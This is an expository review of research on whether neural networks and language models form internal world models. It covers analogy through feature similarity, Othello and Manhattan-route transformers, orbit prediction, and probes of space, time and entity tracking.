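Analogy can also be a way to infer a new fact about one thing from what is known about another. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies cases where two things share a known property and one has a further property. For example, if a chair and a sofa are both used for resting, and a sofa is furniture, a model might infer that a chair is furniture too.

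Their explanation starts with a very simple network in which the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" are initially unrelated. A matrix $V$ turns each into an internal feature vector. Training on "chair is used for resting" and "sofa is used for resting" pushes both feature vectors in the direction that produces "resting", so they become nearly parallel. Training on "sofa is furniture" then adjusts the weights for "furniture" in the direction of the sofa's features. Leaving aside the part that comes from the relation words, the chair's furniture score changes by

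$$\Delta\,\text{score}_{\text{chair}} \propto \langle V a_{\text{chair}},\; V a_{\text{sofa}} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors together. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the chair gets 90% of the sofa's increase. If they are at right angles, it gets nothing. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* had already described this effect in 1986: new knowledge about one concept affects others that have similar patterns of activity.

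The order of training therefore matters. Suppose the network first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture. These facts have nothing in common, so the chair's vector points towards "resting" and the sofa's towards "furniture". When the network later learns that sofas are also for resting, it can store this as one more fact about sofas without moving the sofa's vector closer to the chair's. Xu and colleagues prove that their simple network then does no better than chance on the chair question. The network succeeds if it learns the similarity first or learns everything together, although the proof for the second case requires the similarity facts to appear more often than the others.

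In the proof about order, $V$ stays fixed during the second phase, so the features couldn't become more similar even if later training favoured it. The experiments are important because they mostly lift this restriction. These were the success rates:

| Model | All facts together | Similarity first | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 design, trained from scratch | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
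| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The first row follows the proof's restricted training. A one-layer network trained without the restriction also scored 0.7% when the similarity came last.

The first two models learned invented triples of tokens, while the other three were pretrained models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on English sentences. The results for the pretrained models are harder to interpret, because their pretraining text almost certainly included the fact that chairs are furniture, so some of their correct answers may be recall. Changing the order of training also changes which type of sentence comes last, and a model that has just trained on what things are used for may be worse at questions about categories, regardless of any change in its features. The comparison would be much stronger with invented objects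 and a check for this kind of forgetting.

The mechanism also doesn't separate good analogies from bad ones. In one example from *Feature Resemblance*, a pika has feathers, though real pikas are small, furry relatives of the rabbit. Xu and colleagues count only whether the property transfers, not whether the conclusion is true. A bat and a hawk both fly, so the same process could lead a network that had learned little else about them to classify a bat as a bird.

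### A bridge between two facts

Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why models fail to combine stored facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". If training also includes a statement that maps Hay to Hay, Russ and Hay share a property because both lead to "Hay". Their features become similar, so the network can use Hay's birthplace to answer where Russ's spouse was born. Without this identity bridge, the simple network learns both facts but can't combine them.

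A GPT-2-style model scored 99.7% on such questions with the bridge and 0% without it. This fits what Balesni and colleagues suspect, that a model represents Hay differently as an output than as an input. However, the proof that the bridge is necessary covers only the simplified network. Llama sometimes combined the facts about Nadia's favourite language and its creator without an added bridge, perhaps because ordinary text had already connected the two uses of the word "Scala".

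### From small worlds to ordinary text

The order effect probably matters less in pretraining than in these experiments. If facts about similarities and facts about attributes are mixed throughout the training text, pretraining resembles the condition in which a model learns everything together. The effect is more likely to cause problems in fine-tuning. If a company teaches a model many separate facts about a new product, and only later that the product resembles an old one, the model may transfer little knowledge between the two.

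Both studies give models a way to go beyond recall. The missing analogy "R f Z" wasn't in the training data, so the model couldn't have copied it. But the invented data makes the task easier than it would be with ordinary text, because the two sets use the same relation labels. In ordinary text, one article might describe heat speeding up the reactions in compost, and another might describe neutrons splitting more nuclei in a bomb. A model has to discover that these are the same kind of relation before it can align the two.

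The articles might share a phrase, such as "chain reaction". In Xu and colleagues' theory, that shared description could give the heap and the bomb similar features, so a fact about one, such as the need for a minimum size, could carry over to the other. This would be a real inference, but the model could make it without matching heat with neutrons.

Minegishi and colleagues' model also gets an explicit signal, f, and in the default setup it trains on nine of the ten correspondences. A language model gets no such list for compost heaps and bombs. When they removed f and had the model infer the mapping from matching groups of entities, it could still learn the analogies, but with more difficulty and usually less accurately. In another version, they divided 100 entities among two, four or five sets, with a separate signal for each mapping, and the model learned the analogies every time. So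 the result doesn't depend on having only one pair of sets, but a model trained on web text has to choose among thousands of overlapping subjects, most of which match only in part.

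## Models trained on games, street routes and orbits

To match a compost heap with an atom bomb part by part, a model needs to represent the parts of each. It is hard to check whether a model trained on ordinary text does this, because nobody can write down the whole system that the text describes. Board games are easier to study because their rules are complete and the moves so far determine where every piece is. Researchers can therefore train a network only on lists of moves and test whether it represents the state of the board.

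### Inferring a board from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The same disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

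In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "C4", and the input didn't specify that C4 is next to B4. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether memorisation explained this result, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

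They then trained probes to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, but a probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the model's best layer. The same type of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. After the change, the network's top choices had an average of 0.12 errors per position when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The network couldn't have memorised moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it worked out its moves from a representation of the board.

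The need for a nonlinear probe was a problem, because a more complicated probe might work out part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% using colours.

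The labels matter because a linear probe can only add up weighted numbers. Let $s$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when $s \times p = 1$ and white when it is −1. A linear probe can read $s$ but can't multiply it by $p$ to find the disc's color. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.

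Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### Many small rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game and updating the discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this, one for each move. This model has eight, so it needs a way to work out much of the board in parallel.

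In 2024, researchers who traced the computation through individual neurons found what looked like a large collection of local rules. One neuron became active when the latest move was A4 and there were already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushed the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule didn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and later layers corrected it when it was wrong. Other neurons identified, fairly accurately, about nine-tenths of the 1,036 patterns that make a particular move legal. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm, but they thought it had probably learned only the local rules.

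The earlier result still stands, because the local rules explain how the network computes the board and the interventions show that it uses the board it computes. But the local rules count against Hinton's argument from compression, because the network seems to store much the same geometric rule separately for different parts of the board. Similarly, the transformers trained on artificial grammars seemed to learn one rule separately at different distances. The Othello network has about 25 million parameters, and a smaller one might have had to reuse the same rule more.

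The network can also find legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board was correct. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so a simpler cue may be enough. Changing the represented board still changed the network's moves in these positions, so the network probably combines both methods.

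### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied a harder test to street directions. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "east", with no street names or pictures.

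The researchers trained three transformers, each on a different kind of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks that ended at the destination. On new pairs of intersections, all three gave valid directions at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the transformer trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

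A toy game shows why such good predictions don't guarantee a good map. Suppose Connect 4 had seven columns that each held 1,000 discs, and play continued until the board was full. A move would be illegal only if its column was full. At least one column is full on only about 0.7% of possible boards, so a program that chose columns at random would predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping track of the discs.

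Vafa and colleagues prove that a program that always identifies exactly which next moves are legal must have recovered the whole system. But a program that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of it, because two different positions can allow the same moves for a hundred turns before the difference between them changes which moves are legal.

Their tests therefore look at longer continuations. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same streets are open from there, so the transformer should accept the same continuations after either route. It counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the transformer failed if it rejected any of them after the other.

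The distinction test takes two situations and finds the shortest lists of turns that are possible in one but not in the other. Its recall score is the share of these lists that the transformer accepts in the right situation and rejects in the wrong one. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers replaced some of the transformer's turns with randomly chosen legal ones that kept the destination reachable.

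| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction test (recall) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
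| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The drop from 99% to 69% means that the transformer could plan a perfect route but usually couldn't recover from one wrong turn. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so if the test routes are similar, replacing 1% of turns affects only about a third of them, and nearly all of those must have failed.

Even the random-walk transformer did badly on the compression test, scoring 100% when tested only one turn ahead but 50% with full continuations. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of its routes, using real streets wherever they could. The map had streets running in impossible directions and many flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so the transformer's errors weren't just random mistakes added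 to an otherwise correct map.

The low scores for the other two transformers are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on shortest paths learns to give wasteful turns a low probability even when the street exists, so the distinction test may count a preference for short routes as a missing street. The detour results don't have this problem, because a driver with a map can recover from a wasteful turn.

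The probe in the table identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time, even for the transformers that couldn't handle detours. A probe can therefore identify the current intersection accurately without showing that the model has learned how the intersections connect.

### What carries over to a new task

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network assumes when it learns something new. Suppose someone labels every Othello board 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then fine-tunes the network on a few labelled games. The network can't work out the labels of boards it hasn't seen. But two lists of moves that lead to the same board must have the same label, so a network that organises games by their boards should predict the same label for both. Repeating this with many random labellings shows which games the network treats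 as alike.

Let $m_D(x)$ be the network's answer for a list of moves $x$ after training on the labelled set $D$, and let $B(x)$ be the resulting board. The test measures two probabilities:

$$R = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid B(x)=B(x')\big)$$

$$D_{\text{IB}} = P\big(m_D(x)\neq m_D(x') \mid B(x)\neq B(x')\big)$$

A network needs to score well on both, since it could get a perfect $R$ by giving every game the same answer. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game didn't improve either score. In the four other types of network they tested, learning the game raised the first score and lowered the second.

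The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to output the board itself, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. This makes sense if training rewards only the next move, because a network can treat two boards with the same legal moves as identical without predicting legal moves any less accurately.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier Othello experiments, because a network can use a representation for one task and not for another. Fine-tuning may rely on whichever feature is easiest to adjust, even if the network still represents the board. The networks may also have differed in skill. The paper reports that about 90% of its network's top moves were legal in one passage and nearly 100% in another, compared with 99.99% for the original network.

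### Predicting planets without gravity

The same study also examined the question using planetary orbits, a more familiar example. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated positions from 10 million solar systems. It predicted new positions with an R² above 0.9999.

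They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and $r$ is the distance between them. In our own solar system, it predicted the forces poorly even after seeing 1% of the true values. The researchers next fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

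That comparison is a little unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass. That mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so it can barely be inferred from the planet's positions. But this can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

A simple case shows how a network can predict an orbit without gravity. A planet on a circular orbit moves through the same angle $\theta$ in every time step, so its positions $\vec r_t$ around the sun follow the rule

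$$\vec r_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta\;\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1}$$

A network that estimates $\theta$ from earlier positions can continue the circle indefinitely. Ellipses need a more complicated rule, but that rule doesn't have to involve force either.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original study encoded its data. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so neighbouring bins started with unrelated vectors and the transformer had to learn that they were close together. In the trained transformer, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, which makes a law about distance hard to learn.

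In a simpler experiment with waves, they found that the error in this learned map, $1-R^2$, scaled roughly as $V^{1.33}/D^{1.15}$, where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the amount of data. With twice as many bins, the network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but small errors then build up as the network predicts further ahead. Adding noise to the training data reduced this build-up.

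The amount of history also mattered. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass and the last term is its pull. A transformer that can see only the most recent positions has to compute something like this term, because it doesn't have enough of the orbit to fit a curve. Liu and colleagues report that transformers with a long history learned to fit ellipses, while those with a short one came to represent forces. Their simplified orbits all go around a sun of the same mass, so those transformers had an easier problem. Still, the result shows that a transformer can learn Newton's law from positions if the easier alternative isn't available.

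### Which statistics shape the map

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a system simple enough that we can work out exactly what a perfect predictor would need to know, which is difficult in the orbit experiments. A walker takes 20 steps on a square grid, moving left, right, up or down, and must finish where it started. A small transformer reads up to eight of the walker's moves and predicts the next one.

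If the walker is at $(x, y)$ with $\tau$ steps left, the probability of its next step is

$$P = \tfrac14\left(1-\frac{x+y}{\tau}\,\Delta u\right)\left(1-\frac{x-y}{\tau}\,\Delta v\right)$$

where $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are both −1 for a step left and both +1 for a step right. For a step up they are +1 and −1, and for a step down −1 and +1. Two squares to the right of the start with 16 steps left, the walker goes left with probability 0.32, up or down with 0.25 each, and right with 0.19. Position and time are enough to predict the whole rest of the walk, and the order of the earlier moves is irrelevant.

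Predicting only the next step takes less information. At the starting point, all four directions are equally likely, whether the walker has taken two steps or six. In another version of the task, obstacles leave only up and down open at the starting point and at the points two squares to its left and right, so all three are equivalent for predicting the next step. If the training goal alone determined the representation, the transformer could merge these points.

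The transformer kept them apart. Its attention gave roughly equal weight to every move so far, and the vectors for opposite moves pointed in opposite directions, so averaging them gave the walker's average displacement per step. After right, right, up and left, for example, the average is (¼, ¼), so the walker is one square right and one up from its start. Three numbers, $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken, accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations after the first attention layer. Transformers trained on different versions of the task had very similar maps at this stage, which their later layers converted into the probabilities for each version.

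Recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and carry forward a running summary, predicted equally well but didn't develop as clearly separated a map. The statistics of the walk determine what a perfect predictor must be able to compute, but the architecture affects how the predictor represents it. A transformer can find its position with very little computation by averaging the moves. Nothing similar works for Othello, where one move can flip discs all over the board.

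The experiment is small, and the researchers tested the networks on every possible opening rather than on openings left out of training. It therefore explains the geometry of the map but does not show that the map would help with a new task.

### Why some models recover more

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) describe the evidence from such artificial worlds as inconsistent. Much of the inconsistency seems to come from differences in what the training data requires a network to learn.

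The original Othello study also included a network trained on about 112,000 games from human championships. When Vafa and colleagues gave both Othello networks the tests they had used on the Manhattan routes, the one trained on random games scored 98% on compression and the one trained on championships scored 0%. When one move in ten was replaced by a random legal move, the network trained on random games completed 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship network. Random games include many legal moves that strong players avoid, so a network can predict championship games well without learning what happens after a bad move.

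The championship network also had far less data, which could explain some of the gap. In the Manhattan experiment, however, the training set with simulated traffic had ten times as many routes as the one with exact shortest paths, but the transformer trained on it did no better on compression or detours. Variety therefore probably matters more than quantity, at least at this scale. The comparison between the Othello networks has another flaw. The moves in a championship game reveal something about the players, so even a perfect predictor might expect different moves from the same board in different games.

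Architecture may matter too. In a game where a walker moves along a line of five positions, Vafa and colleagues found that recurrent networks carried the position over to new tasks better than transformers did. One possible reason is that a recurrent network's only record of the past is a running summary, which has to include anything that will matter later. A transformer can look back at the earlier moves, so at each step it can compute only what the next prediction requires.

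Ordinary text is more like championship games than random ones, since people write for a purpose and leave out most of what they could truthfully say. Unlike a list of turns, though, it describes the same places and events from many angles. Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it gave the same answers about which further statements could be true in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a language model can also solve problems reliably without keeping a consistent account of the situation.

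## Reading places, times and situations from internal activity

A city's latitude and the year someone died are easy to look up, so researchers can check whether a language model's activations contain such facts and whether the model uses them.

### Training a probe to find a city

To find out whether a model represents where Paris is, you run the word "Paris" through it and save the activations of one layer at the name's last token. In the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, that gives 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and outputs the sum as a latitude.

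Suppose the layer had only three numbers per token, the weights were 10, −4 and 2, and the offset was 30. If the activations for "Paris" were 2.1, 0.5 and 0, the probe would put the city at 21 − 2 + 0 + 30 = 49° north, which is about right. (These numbers are made up.)

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - a_i\cdot w - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

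where $a_i$ are the activations for place $i$ and $y_i$ is its true latitude. The second term penalises large weights, because a probe with 4,096 weights could otherwise memorise many of the places it was trained on. The test is how well the probe locates places that it has never seen. A second set of weights does the same for longitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained such probes on 39,585 places around the world and on 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They also used smaller-scale data, including places within New York City and a decade of newspaper headlines. These are the R² values on items left out of the probe's training:

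| Model | World places | New York City places | Year of death | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The probes became more accurate through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the probes noticeably worse.

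A probe can produce a good map even if the model doesn't contain one. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in. A probe trained to predict latitude could then give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Norway" a weight of 64, which would put every French town at the latitude of central France. All the information about where the countries are would come from the latitudes used to train the probe.

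Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing scores 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents position itself, since features for larger regions, such as "in Scandinavia", could produce the same result.

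### The same probes on word counts

Word-pair counts already contain a rough map of the United States, so a probe might do well without any of Llama's processing. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models* by training the same kind of probe on static word vectors for the same places and people. For "Caspian Sea", the input was the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea". The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

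Averaged vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. Each article's vector comes from the words around links to it and from the articles it shares links with. The vector is still static, but it belongs to one particular place or person. On the items that have such a vector, the results were:

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Median error |
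|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

On year of death, the R² values for the article vectors and Llama are too close to tell apart. On coordinates, Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia, an older open model, but they match only on R², and Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh many that are nearly right. Pythia's errors seem to be much smaller for most places but very large for some.

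R² also depends far more on getting the country right than on anything else. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, which is better than Llama's. For year of death, knowing the century gives an R² of almost 1. The words used near a name are a good guide to both country and century, because places in one country share a language, institutions and currency, and people from one century share events. Barenholtz found that the vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for places further west were closer to those for the names of American universities.

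All the probes did badly at putting places in the right order within a country. Even Llama's correlation of 0.36 for latitude accounts for only about 13% of the variation. But another of Barenholtz's analyses suggests that Llama represents more of this order than the original probe recovered. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that could be predicted from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe could reduce its error most by sorting places into countries, so its training gave little weight to the finer information. When Barenholtz also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so a linear map from those vectors can't account for most of this finer ordering.

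No probe could locate places on a continent left out of its training. Every R² was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the typical error for American places was 152° of longitude with Llama and 142° with the averaged vectors. A model could have a good internal map and still fail this test, because the probe also has to learn how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees, and almost no place in its training had a longitude like those in the Americas. When Barenholtz left out a period of history instead, Llama scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero.

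The control shows that an accurate probe isn't enough to infer a world model. It doesn't show that Llama has no map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim otherwise. The article vectors also have two advantages over Llama. The place is already identified for them, whereas Llama has to identify it from the name, and they are drawn from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Llama does most of this identification in its layers, since probes on its input vectors score only about as well as probes on averaged word vectors.

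Barenholtz applied the same control to emotions. Anthropic researchers had shown that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict what a character in a story feels, even if the story never names the emotion. Using averaged word vectors on similar stories written by another model, Barenholtz identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A story about grief that never includes the word "grief" still contains words that often appear near it.

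### Changing a date or a state

To find out whether a language model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change its activations.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found one in the smallest Llama 2 model that tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model sentences that stopped partway through the year a work was written, at "19", so the model had to supply the decade. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the most likely decade for all three works they show.

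They also switched off neurons that tracked location and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. One passage described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. With one of these neurons switched off, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its previous value. These passages are the most extreme cases from a large collection, so they show what the neuron contributes to but not how much it usually matters.

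In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a longer computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have used a learned direct link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin".

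Individual neurons in such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes a computation hard to follow. The researchers therefore used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million "features" that are mostly inactive and often correspond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital features together led the model to answer "Austin".

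The trace describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital.

The most informative test replaced the intermediate step, the state. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced that answer, so the model must have been using the state to find the capital. The trace suggests it also had a direct shortcut alongside this two-step route.

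This is one prompt, and the researchers chose it because the method worked on it. They say that tracing gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. When they replaced Texas with places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. Still, the result shows that a language model can combine two stored facts without writing out the intermediate step, which models often failed to do with invented people such as Russ and Hay. It helps that Dallas and Texas appear together in many documents and many kinds of sentences.

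The swap leaves open whether models have maps, because it needs only a link between each state and its capital. A model could have that link without representing how far Texas is from California. A better test would be to shift the longitude that a model represents for a city and see whether its answers about what lies to the west change accordingly. Neither study did this.

### Where the postcard is

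Unlike Dallas's location in Texas, the state of an object in a story can change. If someone takes a key out of a box that held nothing else, a reader can infer that the box is now empty without being told. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found that probes could read the states of such objects from a model's activations. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, later work showed that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases.

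In that later work, from 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster also tested what models output. They gave the models lists of numbered boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to move things from one box to another. Models trained only on text failed completely, even with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which had extra training on computer code, was the first to succeed. A follow-up in 2024 found that open models needed at least 7 billion parameters and a very large amount of code to succeed.

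Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the task was the problem, since most people would need pen and paper for it. They wrote short stories instead. In one, Anna puts a postcard into a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts the watch into the box. The reader then has to say where the postcard is.

Small models are bad at following instructions, so the researchers also tested them without asking a question. They compared the probabilities the models gave to two continuations, one where the character later takes the object from the right place and one where she takes it from the wrong place. Guessing would score 50%. People chose between the same kinds of continuation after reading for at most 40 seconds.

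People averaged 79% accuracy, falling from 89% in the simplest stories to 76% in those with three objects. Pythia models improved steadily with size, from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect even with four objects. Replacing the objects with made-up words such as "kel" changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects people usually keep in boxes.

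They could have used another shortcut, though. In every example story that the paper prints, a model could answer correctly by copying the last place the character is said to have moved the object, without keeping track of anything else in the room. The question is also where an object is, whereas the earlier task was to say what a box contains, which requires combining information from several moves. The easier question may partly explain the difference in results. A story in which Anna carries the whole box into the kitchen would be a better test, because the text would never directly state the postcard's new location.

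The experiment casts some doubt on the earlier emphasis on code, but it can't show that ordinary text is enough, because Pythia's training data also included some code. It also measured only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show how they kept track of the objects.

### Building a map from the prompt

The stories name each location, but a prompt can also describe a layout indirectly. In *ICLR* (2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed unrelated words on a grid. The prompt listed only the words along a random walk between neighbouring squares, without showing the grid. As the walk got longer, the model's activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until their arrangement resembled the grid.

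The measure is again the Dirichlet energy, summed here over pairs of neighbours on the grid. Researchers divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words, so that it doesn't fall merely because all the activations move closer together.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use this map. They call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it.

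In their first experiment, they gave three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 the same kind of walk in two ways. When the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, the model could continue it immediately and reliably chose a neighbouring word. When the walk was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply, and the models did much worse. Yet the models' activations resembled the grid just as closely in both cases.

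The second experiment followed the walk with example pairs of words, each linking a word to the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply this rule to a new word. The models got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid, but that may overstate how well they used the map. On this grid, the rule pairs the eight words in the top half with the eight in the bottom half. Six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

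Some of the models got more than 75% right on this grid when Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models also got almost everything right when given the coordinates. These systems date from 2025, so their failures are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

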